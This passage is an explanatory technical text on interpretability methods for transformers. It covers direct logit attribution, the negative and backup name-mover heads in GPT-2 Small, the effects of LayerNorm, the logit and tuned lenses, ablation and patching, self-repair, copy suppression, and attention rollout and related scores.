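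Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are *negative name movers*. Like name movers, they attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of the OV circuit's output, the original name reached the top five 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head. The two kinds of head would look alike in an attention heatmap, although they have opposite effects on the logit for "Mary". Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads protect the model from high training loss when it makes a confident mistake.

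They traced the rest of the computation back from these heads and found a *circuit*, a part of the network that performs most of the task. It has 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Where it writes | What it mainly attends to | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | The word after the first "John" | The first "John" | Record which word came before |
| Duplicate token heads | The second "John" | The first "John" | Signal that the name is repeated and where it first appeared |
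| Induction heads | The second "John" | The word after the first "John" | Contribute to the same signal |
| S-inhibition heads | The last word | The second "John" | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | The last word | "Mary" | Raise the logit for "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | The last word | "Mary" | Lower the logit for "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | The last word | Various names | Take over if the name movers are removed |

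Direct logit attribution shows only the end of this circuit. It counts only what heads write at the last position, so it leaves out what a duplicate token head writes at the second "John". The S-inhibition heads do write at the last position, but they matter because they change the name movers' queries, and projecting their output onto the logit does not measure that effect.

These heads still receive a direct share, which may look meaningful. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) warns that this apparent meaning is illusory when a component acts mainly through later ones. For example, if an MLP matters because a later head moves its output, we should multiply that output by the head's value and output matrices before projecting it onto a logit.

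When a head acts mainly on the logits, its direct contribution can show exactly what it does. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studies a transformer that places digits in a grid divided into columns and boxes. If a column already contains a digit, one head lowers that digit's logit in every cell of the column and slightly raises it in neighbouring columns. Removing specialised heads confirmed this kind of role. For a head that handles one of the boxes, replacing its output with an average produced a gap of 0.94 logits in the expected direction, compared with −0.11 for a control.

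### What a frozen normalisation scale leaves out

All these shares depend on the final normalisation. We can merge every step of LayerNorm into the unembedding except the division by the standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the whole residual stream, so each component affects the scaling of all the others. Direct logit attribution therefore holds the standard deviation fixed.

On a single prompt, the frozen scale divides every share by the same number, so it does not affect their ranking, but it does matter when comparing prompts. Wang and colleagues left the scale out when they plotted attention weights against projections for many sentences, and they report that approximate corrections gave similar correlations.

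Freezing has a larger cost, because it hides what a component does by changing the scale. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compare the frozen share with the true *direct effect*, which they find by subtracting the component from the final stream and normalising again. Let $r$ be the final stream, $c$ the component's output, $\sigma$ the normalisation scale and $u$ the logit's direction. Ignoring constants, the two measures are

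$$\text{frozen share}=\frac{c\cdot u}{\sigma(r)},\qquad \text{direct effect}=\frac{r\cdot u}{\sigma(r)}-\frac{(r-c)\cdot u}{\sigma(r-c)}.$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives the part that freezing misses:

$$(r-c)\cdot u\left(\frac{1}{\sigma(r)}-\frac{1}{\sigma(r-c)}\right).$$

In an example two-dimensional model with RMSNorm, one component writes (3, 0), another writes (0, 4), and the logit's direction is (1, 0). The final stream is (3, 4), its root mean square is 3.54, and the logit is 3/3.54 = 0.85. The second component's frozen share is zero because it writes at right angles to the logit's direction. But removing it would lower the root mean square to 2.12 and raise the logit to 1.41, so its direct effect is −0.57. The frozen shares of 0.85 and 0 add up to the logit, but the direct effects of 0.85 and −0.57 do not, so using direct effects to correct the error gives up conservation.

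Baroni and colleagues measured the discrepancy for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average gap between the frozen share and the direct effect was 49% of the direct effect's average size. This figure is for the raw logit of the correct next token and may not hold for logit differences. The missing part is proportional to $(r-c)\cdot u$, so a large term common to all tokens' logits would increase the error in a raw logit but cancel in a difference.

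They also retrained GPT-2 models to work without LayerNorm's changing scale. They replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average in one normalisation step at a time and trained the model briefly after each replacement. In the resulting version of GPT-2 Small, the frozen share equals the direct effect exactly, so the error is zero. In a comparison model given the same amount of extra training but with LayerNorm kept, the error was 58%, so extra training alone did not reduce it. Removing LayerNorm made predictions only slightly worse. On a filtered set of texts, the prediction loss of the four GPT-2 sizes rose by 0.03 to 0.10 compared with the best version that kept it.

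The retrained models also show that the changing scale affects the model's confidence. Some neurons in the last MLP, called *confidence neurons*, have large output vectors that affect all logits almost equally. They contribute almost nothing to a logit difference when the scale is frozen, but their outputs can increase the scale, which brings all logits closer together and makes the model less confident. When Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages, the original model's predictions became worse, while the model without LayerNorm was unaffected. That model was also overconfident, although they suspect that losing the effect of these neurons is not the only reason.

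A retrained model does not behave exactly like the original. For example, the share of heads in which the first token receives at least 30% of the attention fell from 55% to 45%, and the largest model made extremely overconfident mistakes on a few unusual texts. Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, a method that estimates causal effects from gradients, so other nonlinear steps probably cause most of that method's errors.

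### The logit lens and the running total

The *logit lens* applies the final normalisation and unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model, as if the remaining layers did not exist. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the two methods: the logit lens reads the running total after a layer, while direct logit attribution isolates what one layer or head added. Writing $x_n^l$ for the stream after layer $l$ and $u_w$ for the direction of token $w$'s logit before scaling, we have

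$$\text{lens after layer }l=\frac{x_n^l\cdot u_w}{\sigma(x_n^l)},\qquad \text{share of layer }l=\frac{(x_n^l-x_n^{l-1})\cdot u_w}{\sigma(x_n^L)}.$$

The change between two lens readings need not equal the layer's share of the logit, because the lens normalises each running total by its own scale. Suppose the stream is (1, 1) before the last layer, the last layer adds another (1, 1), and the logit's direction is (1, 0). With RMSNorm, the lens gives 1 both before and after the layer, so the layer appears to do nothing. Direct logit attribution assigns 0.5 of the final logit to the layer and 0.5 to everything before it.

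*VISIT* (Katz and Belinkov, 2023) uses the same projection to turn the output of a single GPT-2 component into a ranking of tokens. On the prompt about Mary and John, the output of the negative name mover in layer 10 ranks "Mary" last in the vocabulary, and the value vector responsible comes from "Mary" itself. The combined output of that layer's heads ranks "John" first and gives "Mary" a probability of about 2%. But after the model adds this output to the residual stream, the lens gives "Mary" almost 93%. The ranking from a component's output alone therefore does not show which token ranks highest after the model adds that output to the residual stream.

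Components can also combine to favour a token that none of them ranks first. For "The capital of Japan is the city of", Katz and Belinkov found an attention layer whose two largest heads have "Yamato" and "cities" as their top tokens. The lens probability of "Tokyo" is below 1% before this layer and 25% after it. Direct logit attribution with "Tokyo" as the target could measure how much each head added to that token's logit.

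A lens reading makes sense only if the intermediate stream represents information in the form that the final unembedding reads. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens does not produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, the model may represent the same information differently from one layer to the next. The *tuned lens* therefore learns a separate linear map and offset for each layer. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a newer *J-lens*, which uses the average Jacobian from a layer to the top of the model. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, so the J-lens accounts for what later layers usually do to the stream. Both lenses can make the intermediate stream easier to read, but their readings are not parts of the sum the model computed.

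### Splitting a probability across layers

Direct logit attribution cannot divide a probability among components, because the same addition to a logit changes the probability by different amounts, depending on the current logits. Suppose only two tokens are possible, their logits start out equal, and two layers each add 2 to the difference. The first layer raises the probability of the favoured token by 0.38, from 0.50 to 0.88, but the second raises it by only 0.10, from 0.88 to 0.98. Adding the layers in the opposite order would swap these two amounts.

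Nguyen's IG-Lens settles the order by following the residual stream through the layers as the model runs. It uses *integrated gradients*, a method that adds up a function's gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input. Here, the function $f$ applies the final normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax to a stream vector, and returns the probability of the target token. The path runs in straight segments from a baseline, the average stream vector over the sequence, through the stream at each chosen layer to the final stream. If $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the vectors at the two ends of a segment, the layer at its end receives

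$$\int_0^1\nabla f\big(z_{k-1}+t(z_k-z_{k-1})\big)\cdot(z_k-z_{k-1})\,dt=f(z_k)-f(z_{k-1}).$$

The equality holds because integrating a gradient along a path gives the difference between the function's values at the two ends. Summing the segments cancels every intermediate value and leaves the final probability minus the baseline probability. The normalisation and softmax are part of $f$, so this method freezes neither. The standard version does not compute a gradient, since it only subtracts successive logit-lens probabilities.

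The shares can be positive or negative, so they can show a prediction weakening and recovering. When the small Llama model generated "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", the word "capital" received 0.96 of its probability at layer 12, lost 0.08 at layer 14 and gained 0.08 at layer 15. Layer 12 was the first layer Nguyen chose, so its share includes all the change from the baseline up to that layer.

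Nguyen confirmed that the shares add up exactly, but proposed and did not run a causal test of whether removing the layers with large shares lowers the probability more than removing others. Every share is a difference between logit-lens readings, so IG-Lens also has the logit lens's problems in models whose intermediate streams do not match the final unembedding.

### When a model learns how to mix its layers

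Attention residuals, the design used in Kimi K3, replace the plain sum with a weighted mixture. The Kimi Team's *Attention Residuals* (2026) gives the reason: in a standard model the residual stream grows with depth, so each layer's output becomes a smaller part of the whole. Let $o_i$ be output $i$, with $o_0$ the embedding. The input at point $t$ in the model is

$$h_t=\sum_{i<t}\alpha_{t,i}\,o_i,\qquad \alpha_{t,i}=\underset{i<t}{\text{softmax}}\big(q_t\cdot\text{RMSNorm}(o_i)\big).$$

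The vector $q_t$ is learned and stays the same for every input, but the outputs differ from token to token, and so do the weights. The model forms one more mixture of this kind just before the unembedding. An output's direct share of the logit is therefore

$$\alpha_{\text{final},i}\,(o_i\cdot\tilde{u}_w).$$

If we left out the weight, we could rank the components wrongly. Suppose two outputs have projections of +2 and +1, and the final mixture gives them weights of 0.1 and 0.8. Their shares are 0.2 and 0.8, so the output with the smaller projection contributes four times as much.

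Large models use a version that needs fewer resources. It adds up the outputs within each block of layers as usual and learns weights only for whole blocks, so all heads and MLPs in the same block have the same weight in the final mixture. Kimi K3 divides its 93 layers into 8 blocks (Su, 2026, *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*), so there are at most 9 weights to record at each point, including one for the embedding. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with this design, which has 80 billion parameters and blocks of four attention layers and four feed-forward layers.

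The final weights can be quite uneven. In a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 8 blocks, Su found that the effective number of sources in the final mixture averaged 3.6. It would be 9 if the model weighted the embedding and the blocks equally, and 1 if it used only one of them. A component can therefore write strongly towards a logit but contribute little directly if the final mixture gives its block a small weight.

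Just as with attention between tokens, freezing the weights makes the shares add up but hides part of what an output does. An output supplies a vector to the mixture and also helps determine the weights. Su separates the two roles in a gradient, which we can write for a logit $y$. Let $g$ be the gradient of $y$ with respect to the mixture $h$, and let $s_i$ be the score that determines output $i$'s weight. Then

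$$\nabla_{o_i}y=\alpha_i\,g+\alpha_i\,\big(g\cdot(o_i-h)\big)\,\nabla_{o_i}s_i.$$

The first term is the effect of the vector itself, and it is the only one left when we freeze the weights. The second is the vector's effect on the weights. It is zero if the output and the mixture have the same projection onto $g$, because shifting a little weight towards that output then leaves the logit unchanged. Since the weights sum to 1, an output that raises its own block's score also lowers the other blocks' weights, even if it writes nothing that opposes them.

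Learned mixing also makes the logit lens harder to interpret. In a standard model, the stream entering a layer is the part of the final sum computed so far. With attention residuals, each layer's input has its own mixing weights, so a block that dominates the mixture halfway through the model may have almost no weight at the end. To compute a running total, we would have to choose between the weights at that depth, which show what the next layer receives, and the final weights, which show how much of the final logit has been computed.

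## Does a large contribution mean that the model needed it?

The shares in a direct logit attribution can add up exactly and still give a wrong impression of what the model depended on. A later component may cancel what an earlier one wrote, or it may take over when we remove the earlier one. In both cases, removing a component with a large contribution can leave the prediction almost unchanged.

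### Contributions that later heads erase

The residual stream has a limited number of dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components free up space by deleting what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers and a 512-dimensional residual stream. They tracked each component's output with the *projection ratio*. If $b$ is the vector that a component wrote and $a$ is the residual stream at some later point, the ratio is

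$$\text{PR}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}.$$

For example, if a head wrote (2, 0) and the stream is later (1, 5), the ratio is 0.5, so half of what the head wrote is still there.

In 300 samples of the model's training data, the output of head 0.2 (layer 0, head 2) stayed almost fully present until the end of layer 1. After the attention heads of layer 2, the median fraction remaining was only 0.12. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction and together erased about 91% of the output. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted head 0.2's output from the vectors that these six heads used to compute their values, the fraction remaining was 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to head 0.2 and not a coincidence.

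Direct logit attribution lists the writing and the erasing as separate contributions. Janiak and colleagues measured both for the logit difference between the model's top two candidates, at every position in 30 samples. The two had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's contribution on average. If head 0.2 contributes +1, we should expect the erasing heads to contribute about −0.61. Both numbers are correct, but the +1 alone exaggerates how much of the head's output reached the logits. The head may also have helped in a way that neither number measures, because other components can read its output before the erasing heads remove it.

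To expose the problem, they also chose four tokens whose logits head 0.2 tends to raise, including "bottom" and "Church", and wrote a prompt for each that makes the model predict it. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits, and head 0.2 receives a substantial share of the credit. But when they gave the head input from 300 unrelated texts, its share barely changed, so the head was not using the sentence to predict "bottom". The same test greatly changed the shares of the heads that contributed most to each prediction.

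A related pattern occurs in models much larger than GELU-4L. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma but not GPT-2 or Phi, layers tended to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. These measurements don't show how much the reversed vectors would have affected the logits, so we can't use them to estimate how much of a typical attribution cancels out.

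### Removing and replacing components

To measure a causal effect, we have to change something and run the model again. *Ablation* replaces a component's output with a value that should carry no useful information about the prompt, while *patching* replaces it with the same component's output on a prompt we choose. The measured effect depends on the replacement and on where in the model we insert it.

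| Method | What we change | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Set the component's output to zero | What happens if the component writes nothing? |
| Mean ablation | Use its average output over many prompts | What happens without the part specific to this prompt? |
| Resample ablation | Use its output on another prompt, often a random one | What happens if the component responds to the wrong text? |
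| Activation patching | Use its output on a closely matched prompt | Does the component carry what distinguishes the two prompts? |
| Path patching | Replace the output only along chosen routes | Which later components pass the effect on? |
| Attribution patching | Change nothing, and use gradients instead | Roughly what would activation patching show? |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines activation patching as overwriting activations in one run with those from a run on a different input, and lists resample ablation as another name for it.

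*PatchLens* (2026) gives an example of activation patching. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". We record the activations from both runs, then run the Colosseum prompt again with one activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the change in this context. Patching the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run tests whether the model needed the original activation to answer "Paris".

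Path patching applies the same idea to connections between components, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls edges. Wang and colleagues used it to isolate the route from each head to the logits. We could instead replace a head's output only in the input to one later head, so that every other component still receives the original.

Exact patching needs a new run for every component, which is expensive if we want to test every neuron. *Attribution patching* estimates all the effects from one gradient calculation. If $F(a)$ is the logit difference as a function of a component's activation $a$, and $a'$ is the replacement, then

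$$F(a')-F(a)\approx(a'-a)\cdot\nabla F(a).$$

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this estimate as a fast screening score. It is exact only if $F$ is a straight line between the two activations. Suppose $F$ is zero for negative inputs and equal to the input for positive ones. Changing the input from −1 to 3 raises $F$ by 3, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimate is 0. Using the gradient at 3 would give 4.

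### When two heads can do the same job

In a hypothetical model, head A adds 2 to the logit difference between two names. A later head B copies the same name only if head A has not already written it. The rest of the model always adds 1.

| Run | Head A adds | Head B adds | Rest adds | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Without A | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
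| Without B | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Without either | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Head A's contribution is 2 and its causal effect is 0.2. Both numbers are correct. Head A wrote most of the logit difference in the original run, but the difference would have been almost as large without it.

Head B scores 0 on both measures, just like a head that never does anything. We can see its role only if we remove A first, because removing B then causes a drop of 1.8. If we start with neither head, restoring A alone brings back 2, and restoring B alone brings back 1.8. So either head is nearly enough by itself, but the model doesn't need either one as long as it has the other.

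GPT-2 Small does something similar when it chooses between "Mary" and "John". In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed its three name movers. The logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined contribution of eight backup name movers rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they repeated the removal but held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57.

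One way to find such backups is to measure the effect of removing each head, first with the name movers present and then with them absent, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for a ranking based on removing single heads from the intact model.

A component's causal effect therefore depends on the state of the other components. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that activation patching scores mix a component's own effect with its interactions with other components. In GPT-2's name task, this makes some components look unimportant and exaggerates the importance of others.

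### Self-repair

Researchers call it *self-repair* when later components make up for part of what is lost by removing an earlier one. McGrath and colleagues compared contributions with causal effects on 1,209 factual prompts and found that, for most layers and most prompts, removing a layer had a smaller effect than the layer's contribution. They had expected the effect to be at least as large as the contribution, since later layers would also lose one of their inputs.

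In the cases McGrath and colleagues examined closely, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more. Late MLPs that normally lower the top candidate's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a layer that contributed 1 would lower the logit by only about 0.3. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout produces such backups.

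Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and measured the effect on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in the later layers of several model families, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the logit rose after they removed a head that had been raising it.

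Part of this self-repair comes from the final normalisation, which direct logit attribution treats as fixed. Removing a head often makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller scale and the remaining contributions grow. Suppose the logit is 10, of which the head contributed 0.5, and removing the head makes the other contributions grow by 2%, from 9.5 to 9.69. The logit then falls by 0.31 rather than 0.5, so the change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism offsets around 30% of a head's contribution on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

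Another part comes from neurons that had been erasing the head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often had large effects of this kind. For one head that Rushing and Nanda tested in Llama-7B, the most helpful neuron in the final MLP offset at least 10% of the head's contribution in over 40% of cases.

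### Copy suppression

Attention heads that oppose a prediction can also oppose it less after a component is removed. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7, one of the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small. In the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps the model predict "war".

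McDougall and colleagues found this mechanism in the head's weights. When they used a token's unembedding direction as the query input, the best-matching key was that token's own for 96% of the vocabulary. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token placed it among the ten tokens whose logits fell most. When they removed everything the head does except copy suppression and ran the model on ordinary web text, 77% of the head's effect on the output probabilities remained.

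If we remove the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly before head 10.7, so the head suppresses "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative name movers. Backup name movers compensate differently, by attending more to names once the name movers stop copying them.

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these mechanisms together. They removed heads that copy the right name and divided the result as follows:

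$$H=D-R-B-N.$$

$D$ is the removed contribution and $H$ is the actual fall in the logit difference. $R$ is the reduction in copy suppression, $B$ is the change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. After ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the model made up for 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from $B$, 0.32 from $R$ and the rest from $N$.

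They also compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. When they removed heads that contributed 0.5 logits, the 410-million-parameter model made up for 0.55, so its logit difference rose slightly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the logit difference fell by 0.38. One reason is that the smaller model had more copy suppression to release, about 1.1 logits compared with 0.2. Contribution and causal effect were therefore closer in the largest model, but this may not hold beyond sentences about two names. McGrath and colleagues found strong self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model when they removed whole layers on factual prompts.

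### What should replace the missing output?

The discrepancy is not necessarily evidence against contributions. A contribution describes a run that actually took place, whereas ablation can produce a combination of activations that no input would produce. Rushing and Nanda warn that models never learned to respond sensibly to such states, and that some apparent self-repair may be a side effect of forcing the model into them. Setting the output of one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M to zero sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been contributing positively. Only the change in normalisation could have caused this, not any later component.

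The answer also depends on the replacement. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true. They paired each statement with one that differs only in a single fact and has the opposite truth value. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on the original statement and $a'$ on its partner, with midpoint $m$, then setting it to $v$ amounts to a dose of

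$$\lambda(v)=\frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}.$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the opposite statement. Suppose the neuron's value is $a=3$ on one statement and $a'=1$ on its opposite. For the first statement, zero ablation is a dose of −2, which pushes the neuron well past its value on the opposite statement. If the neuron's average over the dataset is 2.5, mean ablation is a dose of 0.5, which leaves half the signal in place.

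Ahmad and colleagues found that the effect of a later unit $r$ on the answer was approximately linear for doses between −1 and 1:

$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda.$$

For example, with $\text{own}_r=0.2$ and $\gamma_r=-0.5$, the unit's effect is −0.3 in the original run, 0.2 at dose 0 and 0.7 at dose −1. The unit would appear to repair 0.5 or 1.0 depending on the replacement, although it responds by the same rule in each case.

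Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. They argue that such units already oppose the signal in normal runs and that ablation releases that opposition, rather than the units switching on in response to damage. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes. However, most of their evidence comes from a single true-or-false task, and they chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth.

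Self-repair also occurs when heads are altered but not removed. Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of ten heads in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The heads' contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

Contributions also depend on a choice of replacement. If we hold every other component and the normalisation scale fixed, replacing an output $c$ with $c'$ changes the logit by $(c'-c)\cdot\tilde{u}$. The contribution $c\cdot\tilde{u}$ is the amount lost when $c'$ is zero, so it compares the actual run with one in which the component writes nothing. A large contribution can disappear under a different replacement. Head 0.2 in GELU-4L receives almost the same credit for "bottom" over "top" whatever the input text, so replacing its output with one from an unrelated text would have little direct effect on that logit difference. Janiak and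 colleagues recommend averaging contributions over prompts with different correct answers, which can cancel out this kind of credit, and using activation patching alongside contributions.

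## How is credit traced from deep layers back to the input tokens?

Direct logit attribution can divide a head's contribution among source positions, but a position in a deep layer no longer represents a single word, because earlier heads have added information from other words to its residual stream. In "A report about the Impressionists", the stream at "Impressionists" may hold much of the model's information about "report". If a head in layer 10 attends to "Impressionists" and raises the logit of "has", some of that credit belongs to "report".

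### How much do tokens mix?

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to measure mixing in BERT. For the vector $x_j^l$ at position $j$ after layer $l$, they gave input token $i$ the share

$$c_{ij}^l=\frac{\lVert\partial x_j^l/\partial x_i^0\rVert}{\sum_k\lVert\partial x_j^l/\partial x_k^0\rVert}.$$

A token has a large share if a small change in its embedding would change the vector a lot. On 408 examples averaging 58 tokens, the median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after layer 6 and 10.7% after layer 12. The position's own token still usually had the largest share, but in the last two layers another token had a larger share at 30% of positions.

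Even so, Brunner and colleagues could usually tell which word belonged to which position. They trained a linear map to turn each final-layer vector back into an input embedding, then picked the closest embedding in the same text, and were right 93% of the time. The original word can therefore be recovered from a vector even when most of the vector's content comes from elsewhere. Recovering "Impressionists" from a position doesn't mean that this word deserves the credit for everything later heads read there.

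In a decoder-only model, the amount of mixing also depends on the position. The first position can attend only to itself, so its stream never receives information from other tokens, while the last position can attend to the whole prompt.

### Following attention weights through the layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed *attention rollout*, which treats the vector at each position as a weighted average of the previous layer's vectors. The weights come from the attention pattern $A^l$, averaged over the heads of layer $l$. To represent the residual stream, rollout averages this pattern with the identity matrix $I$, in which every position keeps its own vector. It then multiplies the layers together:

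$$\hat A^l=\tfrac12A^l+\tfrac12I,\qquad R^l=\hat A^l\hat A^{l-1}\cdots\hat A^1.$$

The entry $R^l_{ij}$ is the share of input token $j$ in the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$.

Take an invented two-layer model and the tokens "report", "about" and "Impressionists", in that order. Suppose that averaging with the identity gives

$$\hat A^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.3&0.7&0\\0.1&0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad\hat A^2=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0.25&0.75&0\\0.1&0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

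There are three routes from "report" to the final vector at "Impressionists". We multiply the numbers along each route and add the results.

| Route from "report" | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in place, then moves to the last position | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Moves to "about", then to the last position | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Moves to the last position, then stays there | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
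| Total | | | 0.25 |

The same calculation gives "about" 0.33 and "Impressionists" 0.42, and the shares sum to 1. If we had looked only at the second layer's attention weights (0.2, 0.6 and 0.2), we would have given "about" most of the credit.

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed *attention flow*, which treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow from a token to the final vector. The smallest weight along a route now limits the flow through it, so the weights are no longer multiplied. In the example, "report" and "about" each get 0.5 and "Impressionists" gets 0.6. These scores sum to 1.6 because the method computes each token's flow separately.

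In a small encoder trained to choose between singular and plural verbs, both methods predicted the effect of blanking out a token much better than the last layer's attention weights did. However, Abnar and Zuidema warned that both would favour early tokens in a decoder. In the matrices above, the first row is always (1, 0, 0), so the first position keeps its whole share, while later positions pass some of theirs to earlier tokens at every layer. If we stacked twelve copies of the second layer, rollout would attribute 94% of the final vector to "report". The first token is often an attention sink, which inflates its share further. Abnar and Zuidema suggested correcting for the number of positions that each token can attend to.

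*AtMan* (2023) reports testing rollout without such a correction on generative decoders. When the input included an image, much of the credit went to the last two image patches, possibly because of the causal mask. Rollout also doesn't use the model's output probabilities, so it would give the same explanation for predicting "has" as for predicting "have" at the same position.

Different attention patterns can also produce exactly the same head output. Brunner and colleagues prove that when a text has at least two more tokens than a head's value vectors have dimensions, infinitely many patterns generally give the same output. BERT's value vectors have 64 dimensions, so a text of a few hundred tokens is well past this threshold. Replacing one such pattern with another would leave the prediction unchanged but could change the rollout. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026)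 accordingly treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads, not of how the model's vectors develop.

Researchers still use attention graphs where a rough guide is enough. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) describes a system that traces flow from a question to an answer through aggregated attention weights, then uses the result to decide which tokens of a model's reasoning should receive more of the reward during training.

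### A shortcut for longer inputs

In a deep model with a long prompt, rollout adds up a huge number of weak routes and tends to spread credit thinly. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, propose a simpler score, MACS, which looks for tokens that receive strong attention in every layer. For each layer, it takes the largest weight that any head gives to input token $i$ from the current position $n$, and multiplies across layers:

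$$C_i=\prod_l\Big(\alpha\max_ha_{ni}^{l,h}+1-\alpha\Big).$$

With $\alpha=0.8$, no factor can fall below 0.2, so receiving no attention in one layer does not reduce a token's score to zero. Suppose one token has maximum weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in two layers, and another has 0.9 and 0.1. Their averages are equal, but the token with steady weights scores 0.36 and the other scores 0.26. MACS then reports how many standard deviations each score lies above or below the average for the input.

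Once the model has generated some text, part of its attention goes to that text. MACS spreads this part evenly over the input tokens before taking the maximum, but leaving out this step made almost no difference on short answers.

MACS needs only the attention weights from the current position, while rollout needs the full attention matrices. On news articles of 173 to 3,936 tokens, MACS used 11% more memory than running Llama 3.1 8B alone and slowed the model by 23%. Rollout ran out of memory on some of the longer articles. In a separate test with 350 questions about short passages, MACS usually highlighted the answer most clearly before the model began to write it.

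MACS does not account for mixing between tokens. It credits attention to a position in layer 25 entirely to the token that entered there, even though the stream at that position may also hold information from other tokens by then. It could also give a very high score to an attention sink, because at least one head in every layer is likely to attend to it. Lan and colleagues' accuracy test would not reveal this, because it ranked only the passage's tokens and excluded special tokens.

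### Measuring what each position supplies

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) improves on rollout for BERT by replacing the attention weights with measurements of the vectors that heads move. For each pair of positions, it adds up the weighted value outputs from all heads. If the two positions are the same, it also adds the vector that the residual stream carries forward. It then passes the sum through the layer's two normalisation steps with the scales frozen and takes the norm of the result. Finally, it multiplies the layers' tables of norms the way rollout multiplies attention matrices.

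GlobEnc therefore measures how much of its own vector each position keeps, whereas rollout assumes it keeps half. This matters a lot in BERT, where Kobayashi and colleagues had found that other positions supply much less than half. On film-review sentences, Modarressi and colleagues found that norm-based token rankings had a correlation of 0.48 with gradient-based rankings when the residual stream's share was fixed at half, and 0.73 when it was measured. Adding both normalisation steps raised the correlation to 0.77, but adding only the first lowered it to −0.21. Including one more component can evidently make an attribution worse if another component that would have balanced it is left out.

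GlobEnc still leaves out the MLPs' outputs, because the output of an activation function can't be divided neatly among its inputs. The MLPs affect the attributions only indirectly, through the scale of the second normalisation.

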